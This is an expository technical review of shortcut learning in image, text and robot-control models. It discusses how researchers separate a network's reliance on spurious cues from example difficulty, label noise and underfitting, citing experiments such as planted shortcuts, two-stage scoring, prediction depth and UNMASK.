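Fazla and Hashemi's repair, which gives each example two scores, deals most directly with hard examples. They train a shortcut model, increasing the weight of the lowest-loss examples after each epoch so that the model stays biased. They then freeze it and train a second model with the log of the first model's probabilities added to its output. Examples the shortcut already explains have little effect on the second model, which pushes it towards the core feature. An example's average loss under the first model measures how badly the shortcut predicts its label, and its average loss under the second measures how hard its core feature is.

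A faint waterbird on an obvious lake should get a low first score and a high second one, while a clear waterbird on land should get the reverse. To check this, Fazla and Hashemi trained one network on the birds alone and another on the backgrounds alone. For the 100 images with the highest core scores, those scores had a cosine similarity of 0.918 with the bird-only network's losses. Losses are never negative, and two lists of similarly large positive numbers have a high cosine similarity even if their order is unrelated, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds.

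The stronger evidence comes from using the scores to choose a tenth of the training data. Fazla and Hashemi first take the examples with high shortcut scores, then use the core scores to choose the rest. The table compares the worst-group accuracy of models trained on this tenth, on a random tenth, and on the tenth with the highest EL2N, a common single difficulty score that rises with the loss. MetaShift and UrbanCars-B are photograph datasets with known shortcuts.

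| Training examples chosen by | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 62.15% | 1.82% | 65.97% | 51.07% |
| Highest single score | 88.13% | 52.67% | 35.19% | 28.53% |
| Two separate scores | 91.91% | 83.37% | 79.40% | 84.27% |

The single score worked much better than chance on Waterbirds and Colored MNIST and much worse on the other two datasets. This may be because its top tenth contained a larger share of conflicting examples than a random tenth in the first two, but mainly hard or odd aligned examples in the others. The accuracies alone can't confirm that. The two scores did better than chance on all four datasets.

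The separation still assumes that the first model learns the shortcut. If the data had no shortcut, the first model would presumably learn the easiest part of the core feature, and the examples it got wrong would get a high "shortcut" score just because they were hard. A mislabelled aligned image would also score high, because the shortcut predicts a different label from the recorded one.

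## How the difficulty of an example affects reliance on a shortcut

A network may have a high loss on an example because the example is hard or because it conflicts with a shortcut. But hard examples can also be aligned with a shortcut, and there is good evidence that networks learn to rely on shortcuts mainly from hard examples that are aligned with them.

### Planting a shortcut in easy or hard examples

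In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) planted the same shortcut in easy and in hard training examples and compared the results. Their main experiment used the CIFAR-10 photographs:

1. Train a network on the original photographs and, after the tenth epoch, measure its error on each training image.
2. Choose one class and draw a vertical line through the middle of its 100 easiest images or, in a separate run, its 100 hardest.
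3. Train a new network on the altered data.
4. Add the line to all test images of a different class, and count how many of them the network assigns to the class that had the line in training.

The measure of error is EL2N, the distance between the network's probabilities and the correct answer:

√Σ(pₖ − yₖ)²

Here pₖ is the probability of class k, and yₖ is 1 for the recorded label and 0 for the other classes. Mulchandani and Kim measured the error before they added the line, so the line could not have affected the error.

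Mulchandani and Kim added a line to 100 training images, which made up 2% of their class and 0.2% of the training set. When the easiest images had the line, the network misclassified almost none of the test images because of it, even when the line was wide. When the hardest images had the line, the network misclassified almost all of the test images. Reliance on the line grew faster than linearly as the researchers moved it to increasingly difficult groups of 100 images.

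The network used the line early in training whether the images with the line were easy or hard, but later stopped only if they were easy. A test of reliance halfway through training could therefore have raised a false alarm about the easy images.

An experiment on MultiNLI gave a similar result. Mulchandani and Kim removed all sentence pairs with negation words, then added "never" to the end of 100 of the remaining 57,498 contradictions. They tested the model on pairs that also ended in "never" but were not contradictions.

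| Contradictions with "never" in training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 67.42% |
| The 100 easiest | 55.22% |
| The 100 hardest | 1.04% |

Mulchandani and Kim conclude that examples with easy core features do not contribute to reliance on the shortcut. The 12-point drop in the second row suggests they contribute a little, but the hard examples clearly matter far more.

Some of the effect may come from label noise. The hardest 100 images in a class of 5,000 probably include a few with wrong labels, and in those images the line is the only evidence for the recorded label. Repeating the experiment after checking the labels would show how much this matters.

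### Why these examples can have a low loss

An example's pull on the network is 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. This suggests why hard examples contribute so much to reliance on a shortcut. Suppose a network has learned to recognise birds but not backgrounds, and gives a clear waterbird on a lake a probability of 0.95. That image has a pull of only 0.05, so it does little to make the network learn about lakes. A waterbird too faint to recognise has a probability of 0.5, so its pull is 0.5, ten times as strong. The easiest way for the network to reduce its loss on that image is to use the lake.

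The faint waterbird contributed more to the network's reliance on the background than the clear one did, but a search for high-loss examples would miss it once the network has learned to use the lake.

The experiments with the line and with "never" also had no training examples that conflicted with the shortcut. Every image with the line belonged to one class, and every sentence pair with "never" was a contradiction. An error set therefore could not have contained any conflicting examples, even though the networks relied on the shortcut almost completely.

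Mulchandani and Kim also added the line to images at random and checked where those images fell in a ranking by difficulty. With a strong shortcut, which misled the network on 58.0% of the test images, almost all the images with the line were in the easier half. With a weaker one, which misled it on 13.76%, they were spread evenly across the ranking. Selecting images by high loss would therefore have been worse than chance at finding those with the strong shortcut and no better than chance at finding those with the weak one.

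### Removing the hardest examples

If a few hard examples cause most of the reliance on a shortcut, removing them should reduce it. Mulchandani and Kim tested this by training a network to tell men from women in CelebA photographs. Only men wore glasses in the training data, so the network tended to misclassify women with glasses. Removing the hardest tenth of the men with glasses considerably improved accuracy on those women, while removing up to 97% of these men, starting with the easiest, did not. The paper describes the hardest tenth as 1% of the training set, but the counts in its appendix imply 250 of 10,000 images, or 2.5%.

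This test required knowing who wore glasses. Mulchandani and Kim then removed the hardest examples in each class without using that information, and reliance on the shortcut still fell. Removing the hardest examples also reduced reliance in photographs of skis and dog sleds, which share shortcuts such as snow and trees. This works because examples with a weak shortcut are spread evenly over the range of difficulty, so the hardest examples in each class include some of those that cause the reliance.

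Just Train Twice does the opposite with hard examples, repeating them instead of removing them. When the shortcut is strong, the hardest examples are mostly the conflicting ones, and removing them does a lot of damage. Results from Fazla and Hashemi show how much. They removed a fifth of each training set, either at random or by taking the examples with the highest EL2N, and measured worst-group accuracy:

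| Fifth removed | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 79.44% | 36.02% | 72.45% | 61.87% |
| The hardest | 28.56% | 0.00% | 65.97% | 32.67% |

For strong shortcuts, Mulchandani and Kim use group labels to remove only the hard examples aligned with the shortcut. This raised worst-group accuracy from 74.81% to 90.93% on Waterbirds and from 65.9% to 75.88% on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds they also made the two classes equal in size, which probably accounts for part of the gain.

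So whether to repeat hard examples or remove them depends on how strong the shortcut is. Someone who hasn't identified the shortcut usually won't know its strength either, and can't tell from the list of hard examples which to do.

### Suspiciously easy examples

Since a strong shortcut lowers the loss on hard examples, an unexpectedly low loss might be a better warning sign than a high one. This is why Murali and colleagues use prediction depth, the number of layers a network needs to settle on its answer. To calculate it for an image:

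1. Record the network's internal features at each layer, for the image and for a sample of training images.
2. At each layer, find the 29 training images whose features are closest to those of the image, and use their labels to predict its label.
3. Find the earliest layer from which this prediction stays the same through to the last layer.

Networks tend to detect simple patterns such as edges and patches in their early layers and more complicated ones later, so a small prediction depth suggests that the network used a simple feature. Unlike an error set, prediction depth doesn't require conflicting examples.

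Murali and colleagues first tested it on the KMNIST characters, with and without the white patch. These are the average depths in a 16-layer network:

| Images | Average prediction depth |
|---|---|
| KMNIST with the patch | 1.1 |
| MNIST digits | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothes | 3.9 |
| KMNIST without the patch | 5.0 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 6.8 |

The network trained with the patch was right on only about 8% of the characters without the patch, compared with about 98% for a network trained on the original images. The same patch also reduced ensemble uncertainty, which is a similar warning.

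They also studied two chest X-ray datasets. In one, the images of COVID-19 patients came from a different source than those of other patients. In the other, most of the pneumonia images came from one collection and most of the healthy ones from another. In both, many predictions settled within the first four layers of a 121-layer network. Heat maps showed that these layers responded to areas outside the lungs, probably because the images contained marks that showed their source.

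The pneumothorax data, with chest drains as the shortcut, gave a less extreme result. There were peaks at layers 4 and 40 after a single epoch, and they stayed about the same size throughout training, while a peak at layer 88 grew as the network learned the harder images. Average depth was 53 when all the pneumothorax patients had drains and 75 when none did. The average loss also differed, at 0.12 bits with drains and 0.23 without, so the shortcut roughly halved it. (The disease itself may look different in treated patients, which could explain some of this.)

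The accuracy curves did not show the problem, because a network can reach high accuracy by using a shortcut that works throughout the training data.

### Telling a shortcut from an easy task

A low loss or a small prediction depth may only mean that the task is easy. For example, MNIST digits have an average prediction depth of 2.2 without any planted shortcut. Murali and colleagues use three further kinds of evidence to distinguish an easy task from a shortcut.

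One way to judge difficulty is by how hard people find the task. Radiologists find pneumothorax difficult to diagnose, so a network that diagnoses it in four layers may be using a shortcut. This is a sensible reason to investigate, but people and networks don't always find the same things difficult. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (Sourget, Claßen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which networks identified patients' ethnicity from chest X-rays, which radiologists can't do.

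Heat maps can show which part of the image the network uses. Someone still has to judge whether that part is relevant, which is easy for a mark outside the lungs and harder for an unfamiliar texture inside them.

The most convincing evidence comes from removing the correlation and training again. Murali and colleagues first trained on photographs in which 90% of the cows were on grass and 90% of the birds were on water. Many predictions settled in the first layer, and accuracy was 59.9% on test images with the backgrounds reversed. When they trained on equal numbers of each combination of animal and background, the predictions settled later and accuracy rose to 80.2%. This shows that the background had made the task easier, but researchers can only make this comparison once they suspect the background.

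An easy feature can also be valid. Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of a Failure*, trained networks to detect prostate tumours in infrared images, which record the chemical composition of tissue at each point. When they averaged each image into a single spectrum, removing all spatial detail, test accuracy fell from 76.4% by less than half a percentage point. The network had apparently learned little useful information about the tissue's shape or texture.

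The spectrum is easy to learn, and it is informative because tumours differ chemically from healthy tissue. The infrared network was right about three quarters of the time on new patients, but relying on the spectrum limited its accuracy. Networks trained on ordinary stained images of the same tissue reached 83.9%, and they made more use of texture and fine detail on harder images, while the infrared networks kept relying mainly on the spectrum. Oh and colleagues think that the spectrum fitted most of the training images so well that there was little pressure to learn anything else.

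Removing the hardest 5% of the infrared training images raised test accuracy by 2.36 points, and using Just Train Twice raised it by 4.0 points. Both gains are smaller than the uncertainty in the accuracies, which is about 5 points, so they are weak evidence about why those images were hard.

### Confidence during training in a chest X-ray study

Sourget and colleagues used a plot called a data map to show how a network's confidence in the correct label changed during training. The map plots each image by the average and standard deviation, over all epochs, of the probability the network assigned to the correct label. An image with a high average and a low standard deviation was easy from the start. They plotted test images, which the network could not have memorized.

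They trained networks to detect pneumothorax using PadChest, a collection of chest X-rays from one hospital with two makes of scanner. The training set contained about 43,000 images from each scanner, but 270 pneumothorax cases came from the Philips scanner and only 36 from the Imaging Dynamics scanner, so the disease was about 7.5 times as common in the Philips images.

The network gave unusually low probabilities to three of the 77 pneumothorax cases in the test set. These three were the only test cases from the Imaging Dynamics scanner. If the network used the scanner as a shortcut, they are the examples where the shortcut conflicts with the label, and the warning sign was low rather than high confidence.

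When Sourget and colleagues trained the network only on Philips images, its AUC on Imaging Dynamics images rose from 0.525 to 0.666. A scanner shortcut could explain this improvement, because the scanner can't predict the label when every training image comes from the same one. Faintness in the three positive cases could have produced the same plot, but it can't explain the improvement. With only three positive cases and standard deviations of about 0.1, however, the rise could easily be chance. The scanners also separated clearly among the thousands of images from patients without pneumothorax, which is probably better evidence for the shortcut.

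### Scoring the core feature and the shortcut separately

Loss is a problematic warning sign, whether high or low, because it combines the difficulty of the core feature and the effect of the shortcut in one number. Fazla and Hashemi illustrate this with Waterbirds, where the backgrounds can be removed. They calculated EL2N for two images using one network trained on the full photographs and another trained on the birds alone. The scores differed considerably between the two networks, and they point out that a common bird can score as harder than an unusual one only because of its background.

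Plots for the whole training set show the same pattern as the two illustrative images. EL2N was consistently higher for conflicting images than for aligned ones, but the separate score for the difficulty of the bird was similar whatever the background.

Their condition for early loss to follow the shortcut is βₛ(2α − 1) > β꜀, where βₛ and β꜀ are the strengths of the shortcut and core features and α is the share of aligned examples. It comes from comparing how fast the network learns each feature. At the start of training, all examples push the network towards the core feature, so its contribution grows at rate β꜀/2. Aligned examples push the network towards the shortcut and conflicting ones push it away, so the shortcut's contribution grows at rate βₛ(2α − 1)/2. If the shortcut's contribution grows faster, the loss on conflicting examples rises.

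This version of the theorem gives every example the same core strength, so it can't show what happens when some birds are clearer than others. In a more general version, each example has its own strengths, cₖ and sₖ, and the network's score for the correct label initially changes at a rate of

½(C·cₖ + S·sₖ) for aligned examples and ½(C·cₖ − S·sₖ) for conflicting ones

C is the average core strength. S is the average shortcut strength, with conflicting examples counted as negative. The following table uses invented strengths for five images, with C = 1 and S = 1.8. A positive rate means the loss starts to fall.

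| Image | Core strength | Shortcut strength | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical aligned image | 1 | 2 | 2.30 |
| Faint waterbird on an obvious lake | 0.2 | 2 | 1.90 |
| Clear waterbird on an indistinct lake | 3 | 0.5 | 1.95 |
| Typical conflicting image | 1 | 2 | −1.30 |
| Clear waterbird on indistinct land | 3 | 1 | 0.60 |

The faint waterbird and the clear waterbird on an indistinct lake have almost the same rate, so their early losses would be nearly identical, even though the network fits the first by its background and the second by the bird. The last image conflicts with the shortcut, but its loss falls from the start. Early loss therefore follows the shortcut for typical examples but not for all.

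Fazla and Hashemi's two-stage training is meant to separate the two kinds of difficulty. The first model, the shortcut model, gives each training example a new weight after every epoch:

weight = e^(−loss / median loss)

An example's weight is close to 1 when its loss is near zero, 0.37 when its loss equals the median, and 0.007 when its loss is five times the median. Conflicting examples soon have little influence. The model also trains for only a tenth of the usual number of epochs, so it has less time to learn the core feature.

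If zₖ is the second (core) model's score for class k and pₖ is the shortcut model's probability for that class, the core model trains on the combined score

zₖ + ln pₖ

Converting these scores to probabilities makes the probability of class k proportional to pₖ·e^(zₖ). Before the core model has learned anything, the combined prediction is therefore the same as the shortcut model's. Suppose the shortcut model gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.95 on a lake and 0.05 on land. A waterbird then has a pull of 0.05 on a lake and 0.95 on land. To raise the combined probability for the bird on land to 0.5, the core model has to score "waterbird" higher than the other class by ln 19, or about 2.94, without help from the background.

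The formula also handles the kind of example that Mulchandani and Kim identified. A faint waterbird on an obvious lake has a pull of only 0.05 from the start, so it no longer pushes the network to learn about lakes. Its core score can still be high because Fazla and Hashemi calculate it without the added term.

### How much the core score contributes

Training on the tenth of the data that Fazla and Hashemi select with the two scores also gave 6 to 27 points higher worst-group accuracy than training on the full dataset, depending on the benchmark. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose by about 11 points, but average accuracy fell from 97.97% to 92.83%.

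Much of this gain could come from including more conflicting examples, and selecting those needs only the shortcut score. To isolate the effect of the core score, they ran another test in which they used true group labels to select the conflicting examples, then filled the remaining places with aligned examples chosen either at random or by core score. In total, they selected a tenth of the data, or a fifth for MetaShift.

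| Aligned examples chosen | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 92.67% | 71.68% | 80.79% | 84.00% |
| By core score | 92.06% | 88.26% | 85.42% | 85.20% |

The core score made little difference on Waterbirds and UrbanCars-B. It helped most on Colored MNIST, although results from the random selections there varied widely, with a standard deviation of almost 14 points. On Colored MNIST, the method chose the aligned images with the lowest core scores, which are the clearest digits. This fits Mulchandani and Kim's finding that aligned examples with hard core features should be left out. On the other datasets, the method chose images from the whole range of difficulty.

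### If the first model learns more than the shortcut

The separation depends on the shortcut model learning only the shortcut. Fazla and Hashemi checked this on Waterbirds by comparing the shortcut model's average losses with those of their background-only and bird-only networks. The cosine similarity was 0.823 with the background network and 0.568 with the bird network. For a model biased with generalized cross-entropy, as in Learning from Failure, the figures were 0.769 and 0.637. Their shortcut model was therefore closer to the ideal, but cosine similarities between losses, including the 0.568, are generally hard to interpret.

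Both scores become less reliable if the shortcut model also learns to recognise the clearest birds. A clear waterbird on land then gets a low shortcut score and may be left out of the group meant for conflicting examples. Training also does less to teach the core model what makes those birds recognisable, because the shortcut model's predictions already account for it, so the core model's loss on them may be too high. This is most likely when the shortcut isn't much simpler than the core feature, as in the staircase data of *Complexity Matters*.

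This method would have a different problem if the easy feature were valid. On the infrared images, the shortcut model would presumably learn the spectrum, and the core model would then learn to ignore the most useful information in the data. Oh and colleagues did not test this method, but they tested two others, SiFeR and ReBias, that suppress simple features learned early. SiFeR raised accuracy by 3.6 points and ReBias by 2.6. Converting the infrared images into artificial stained ones before training raised it by 6.8 points, so the infrared images contained more usable information. Oh and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to SiFeR and ReBias suppressing features that were partly valid.

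## Experiments that separate shortcut reliance from difficulty and underfitting

Scores calculated from losses can suggest why an example has a high loss, but testing that explanation requires an experiment that changes one possible cause and holds the others fixed. The basic design varies the shortcut feature and difficulty independently. On Waterbirds, a researcher could paste each bird onto both a lake and a forest, using some birds that are easy to recognise and some that are hard. The difficulty rating has to come from something other than the loss under test, such as people's judgements or a network trained on the birds alone.

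The shortcut effect is the change in loss when someone switches only the shortcut feature, so that it points to the wrong label instead of the right one. The difficulty effect is the change when a hard bird replaces an easy one on the same kind of background. The interaction is the shortcut effect on hard images minus the shortcut effect on easy ones. The mean losses in this example are invented:

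| | Network that uses the background | Network that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, aligned | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Easy, conflicting | 1.60 | 0.06 |
| Hard, aligned | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Hard, conflicting | 2.40 | 0.72 |
| Shortcut effect, easy images | 1.55 | 0.01 |
| Shortcut effect, hard images | 1.70 | 0.02 |
| Difficulty effect, aligned images | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Difficulty effect, conflicting images | 0.80 | 0.66 |
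| Interaction | 0.15 | 0.01 |

Suppose that someone flags every image with a loss above 0.6, and assume that each image has the mean loss of its kind. Of 1,000 images, 5% are conflicting, and 10% of both the conflicting and the aligned images are hard. For the first network, the rule flags 45 easy conflicting images, 5 hard conflicting ones and 95 hard aligned ones, so 34% of the flagged images are conflicting. For the second network, it flags only the 100 hard images, of which 5% are conflicting, the same share as in the whole dataset. Both lists include the same 100 hard images. A person who saw only one list would have trouble telling which network it came from, even though the two networks' shortcut effects differ by a factor of about 100.

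The interaction is harder to interpret because it depends on the scale. In the first network, switching the background raises the loss slightly more for hard images than for easy ones. But if we convert the losses to probabilities, the probability of the correct label drops from 95% to 20% on an easy image and from 50% to 9% on a hard one, so the background seems to matter more for easy images. Reporting all four losses is safer than drawing conclusions from the sign of the interaction.

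A classifier can also reasonably show some shortcut effect on hard images. If a bird is invisible and 95% of birds stand on the matching background, the best prediction assigns a probability of 0.95 to the label that matches the background. Switching the background would then raise the loss from 0.05 to 3.00. For this reason, *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* measures shortcut bias by how far a classifier's use of features departs from that of an optimal classifier. A large effect on easy images is stronger evidence of shortcut reliance, because a clearly visible bird makes the background almost redundant.

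Some benchmarks are built with crossed features. *DiagViB-6* (2021) uses images that vary in six features, including hue and shape. Each experiment uses three values of each feature, which gives 729 combinations. Two of the features are correlated in training, and the test images break that correlation.

### What each cause predicts

Crossing two features tests for one shortcut, but separating all the usual causes of a high loss requires several interventions. The table shows how each intervention should change the loss on a set of flagged examples if only one cause is at work. It assumes that the flagged examples stay out of the training data, because a network can lower the loss on any training example by memorizing it.

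| Cause | Switch the shortcut feature | Retrain where it is uninformative | Add training or capacity | Correct the labels | Add examples of the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut reliance | falls sharply | falls | falls if the network goes on to learn the core feature | no change | falls only if enough of the new examples conflict |
| Intrinsic difficulty | little change | little change | little change | no change | may fall slightly |
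| Underfitting | little change | little change | falls | no change | may fall |
| Label noise | little change, unless the network also uses the shortcut | little change | little change, or rises | falls sharply | little change |
| Rare class | little change | falls if retraining also balances the classes | little change | no change | falls |

Several of these predictions overlap, so one test is rarely enough:

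| Result | Causes that could produce it | Pair of tests that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Loss falls when the shortcut feature is switched | shortcut reliance, or a wrong label in a network that uses the shortcut | switching the feature and correcting the label |
| Loss falls after retraining on balanced data | shortcut reliance or a rare class | retraining with the class sizes unchanged, and adding examples of the class with the same mix of backgrounds |
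| Loss falls with more training | underfitting, or a shortcut that fades as the network learns the core feature | training longer, and switching the feature both before and after |
| Loss falls with more examples of the class | a rare class or underfitting | adding examples, and training longer on the original data |

Switching the background can lower the loss on a mislabelled image just as it does on a correctly labelled image that conflicts with the shortcut. For example, a waterbird on a lake might have the recorded label "landbird". A network that uses the background predicts "waterbird", so the loss is high. If the bird is moved to a forest, the network predicts "landbird" and the loss falls. The loss also falls when a correctly labelled waterbird is moved from land to a lake. In both cases the switch shows that the network uses the background, but the mislabelled image was originally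 aligned with the shortcut, and its high loss came from the wrong label.

No intervention in the table tests directly for intrinsic difficulty. Researchers mostly infer it when nothing else lowers the loss, but a shortcut that nobody thought to switch would produce the same result. Asking people to classify the flagged examples helps, because an image that people find easy needs some other explanation.

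Correcting labels works best as a test if the researcher keeps the same network and recalculates the loss from its existing predictions. Retraining on the corrected labels would change the network as well as the labels. In the two-colour version of Colored MNIST, for example, Jo and colleagues note that a quarter of the labels are wrong by construction. Correcting them would raise the share of images in which shape matches the label from 75% to 100% and lower the share for colour from 85% to 67.5%, so colour would be much less useful to a retrained network.

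Gradients can help decide which labels to check first. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (Bathula and Joshi, 2026) measures how many directions the training examples' gradients spread over. This number rises while a network memorizes wrong labels and falls once it has fitted them. The researchers also calculate how much the number would drop without each example. In experiments with planted errors, between 69% and 96% of the 100 examples with the largest drops at the peak had wrong labels, depending on the network and dataset. With real annotation errors in CIFAR-10N, the share was 94%. However, these experiments did not include known shortcuts, and a network might spread its gradients in the same way if it individually memorizes examples that conflict with a shortcut. A high ranking is therefore a reason to recheck a label, but not enough to change it automatically.

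### Swapping and removing images in an error set

Liu and colleagues ran two tests on the Waterbirds error set that help separate group membership from individual difficulty. Swapping each image for a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy only from 86.7% to 86%, while removing the waterbirds on water lowered it to 80.7%. If Just Train Twice had worked by finding individually difficult images, the random swaps should have lowered accuracy much more.

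The swap is a weaker test for waterbirds on land, however. The error set held about 49 of the 56 in the training set, so a random draw of 49 would replace only about 6 of them, compared with nearly 120 of the 136 waterbirds on water. The experiment therefore shows that which waterbirds on water get extra weight hardly matters, but it gives little evidence about waterbirds on land, the group on which plain training does worst.

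The swap also doesn't show why the original images had a high loss, because it only measures what is useful for retraining. The first network may well have misclassified the faintest waterbirds on water, and giving extra weight to clearer ones could still help just as much.

Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set raised the share of conflicting images from about 45% to about 97%, yet worst-group accuracy fell by 6 points. This drop is harder to explain if the error set is treated as a flawed list of conflicting images. The aligned images evidently helped, probably in part by improving class balance.

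A second possible reason is that the correction created the opposite shortcut. Without the waterbirds on water, all the waterbirds with extra weight are on land. If the second network is trained on each of them more than about 21 times per epoch, waterbirds on land outnumber waterbirds on water in its training, and land starts to predict "waterbird". Repeating the removal while adjusting the weights to keep the classes balanced would show which explanation matters more.

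### Counting failures that follow the cue

A model can fail on conflicting examples without following the shortcut, so it helps to look at what the model did when it failed. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Listening Becomes Easier* for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In one simulated experiment, they trained each model on two tasks, each of which involved picking up a bowl from a different place. Each task had its own camera angle, so a model could tell the tasks apart without using the instruction.

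They then tested each instruction with the other task's camera angle. They counted an episode as following the cue if the gripper was closer to the wrong bowl when it first closed. These are the results for the largest difference in angle, with the last column calculated from the two before it:

| Model | Success, usual angle | Success, crossed angle | Followed the angle | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
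| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37% | 4% | 45% | 51% |
| π₀ | 70% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| π₀.₅ | 66% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

π₀ almost always carried out the task that matched the camera angle, while SmolVLA never did, even though the two models look about equally dependent on the angle when judged by success alone. All four models trained on the same demonstrations, so the correlation in the data can't explain the difference.

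A robot that chose between two bowls at random would reach for the wrong one about half the time, so SmolVLA-V1's cue-following rate of 45% is weak evidence that it used the angle. That rate also had a standard deviation of 26 points over three training runs. The 99% rate for π₀ leaves little doubt that it used the angle.

A cue-following rate of zero doesn't fully rule out an effect of the cue either. Gerigk and colleagues developed a training method, task scrubbing, that makes it harder for a model to identify the task from the images. It raised SmolVLA's success at the crossed angle from 10% to 73%, even though SmolVLA had not been reaching for the wrong bowl. The method may have fixed an unrelated problem. Alternatively, the unfamiliar pairing of angle and instruction may have disrupted the robot's movements without changing which bowl it aimed for, an effect the cue-following rate would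 miss.

Models also followed the cue more often when it was stronger. In a test with a real robot, the colour of a cup indicated where to place it during training. SmolVLA followed the colour in none of the 40 crossed trials. When a towel in the background also indicated the target, another SmolVLA model followed the cues in 27.5% of trials, and the rate for SmolVLA-V1 rose from 17.5% to 100%. Each figure comes from a single trained model.

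The same count works for classifiers with three or more labels. In the ten-digit version of Colored MNIST, if a network's errors on conflicting images were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, about 11% would match the digit associated with the image's colour. A share near 100% would show that the network relies on colour, while a share near 11% would point to difficulty or underfitting. With two labels, the count can't distinguish these explanations, because every error on a conflicting image matches the shortcut.

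### Planted confounders

An experimenter who plants a shortcut knows which examples conflict with it, and can therefore check whether a diagnostic test works. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used this approach with small datasets. In one, called Squares, the task is to tell dark squares from bright ones, and the brightness of the background is the shortcut, or confounder. They also added a watermark to photographs of faces and varied its opacity according to whether the person was smiling. For two other datasets, they selected existing images to strengthen a correlation.

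Each dataset had 800 training images, and the shortcut matched the label in 98% of them. This left 8 images in each of the two conflicting groups. The table gives the lowest accuracy in any group:

| Task | Shortcut | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | background brightness | 100% | 1.8% |
| Smiling or not | watermark | 12.5% | 7.3% |
| Blond or not | gender | 100% | 38.2% |
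| Healthy or cancerous tissue | hospital's colour cast | 100% | 9.2% |

Three of the four networks had empty error sets while relying heavily on the shortcut, so a crossed comparison has to use new images.

The published accuracies imply that the smile network still misclassified about 82 training images. These included 13 of the 16 conflicting images, but 84% of the misclassified images were aligned. The network may have misclassified some of the aligned images because their watermarks had intermediate opacity, which would be a weak cue even for a network that relied on the watermark.

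The Squares dataset allows a finer version of the crossed design because the brightness of the square and the brightness of the background both vary continuously. A square just above the cut-off between dark and bright is hard to classify, and a very bright one is easy. Delzer and Bender generated images over the whole range of both features and plotted the network's output. A network that used only the square would change its prediction at the cut-off, whatever the background. The predictions of the network they tested depended almost entirely on the background, even for very dark and very bright squares.

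The study also shows how retraining on balanced data can fail as a diagnostic. DFR retrained the last layer on only 8 images from each group, and average accuracy over the four groups in Squares rose only from 51.1% to 52.1%. Someone using this result to test whether the background mattered would have wrongly concluded that it didn't. A method that added generated images with altered features raised the average to 94.5%. When conflicting examples are scarce, a failed correction may only mean there was too little data to learn the core feature.

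### Editing text cues with UNMASK

A planted shortcut can validate a test, but people usually want to find shortcuts that nobody planted. Ravuru and Srivastava built UNMASK to propose and test such cues in text classifiers. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads 5,000 examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short expression that a computer can evaluate as true or false for any text.
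2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that go with a particular label in one part of the data and again in a separate part.
3. Among examples that contain the pattern but have a different label, UNMASK checks whether the classifier predicts the pattern's label unusually often.
4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern and keep the meaning. The expression confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning.
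5. UNMASK measures how much the classifier's probability for the pattern's label falls.

The third step measures a cue-following rate, and the last two in effect switch the shortcut feature. On MultiNLI, the language model proposed 625 patterns, and UNMASK selected ten for causal testing. Four of them show that the strength of a pattern's correlation with the label is a poor guide to how much the tested model uses it. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the pattern, and the fourth column gives the drop in probability after the edit.

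| Pattern | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Drop (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | follows | 3.49 | 15.0 | BERT and RoBERTa |
| Negation in the second sentence | contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | BERT and RoBERTa |
| "There", "is" or similar, then "no" or "none" | contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 | BERT only |
| "Always" or similar, then "never" or similar | contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | neither |

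Ravuru and Srivastava are right that a strong correlation doesn't guarantee that a model exploits it, but RoBERTa provides better evidence for this than the last row, which they use. For three patterns that BERT used, RoBERTa's probabilities changed by less than 3 points, with confidence intervals that included zero. The drop of 7.4 points in the last row is about the same as for negation. That row's pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, or roughly 20 of the 5,000 pairs, so the test probably had too few examples to confirm an effect.

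In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. An error rate of 6% could lower the average probability by at most 6 points, and all nine effects confirmed for BERT were larger than that. An effect of 4 points would be harder to trust, even though it would exceed UNMASK's 3-point threshold. When a text contains several patterns, the edit removes them together, so the drop is an upper limit on what any one of them contributed.

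Film reviews made a useful negative control. Words such as "excellent" and "stupid" correlated strongly with the label in two collections of reviews, but UNMASK confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test. The classifier must still have used positive and negative language, because it was accurate. Since the edits kept the meaning, other words presumably expressed the same opinion. The test therefore separated dependence on particular words from dependence on the sentiment they convey.

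### Whether a cue is usable, used or misleading

Many researchers test a cue by training a model on that cue alone, such as the background without the bird, or the second sentence of a pair without the first. High accuracy shows that the cue is usable, but not that a model with the full input uses it. A background-only classifier would score 95% on the Waterbirds training set whether or not any other network used the background. In the title of a 2022 paper cited by Ravuru and Srivastava, Srikanth and Rudinger write that such baselines show that language models "can ignore context, but they don't".

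After task scrubbing, most of Gerigk and colleagues' robot models no longer followed the visual cue, but a simple classifier could still predict the task from their visual features. Finding a shortcut in a model's internal features is therefore poor evidence that the shortcut affects the output. Swapping the target and the shortcut, as Nam and colleagues did, gives better evidence because it changes what the network learns to use.

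A model's use of a cue doesn't prove that the cue is misleading. On CivilComments, removing religious words lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43.0 points. Removing insults such as "idiot" lowered it by 66.8 points, more than any other pattern UNMASK found. But an insult is part of what makes a comment toxic, so a good classifier should react to it.

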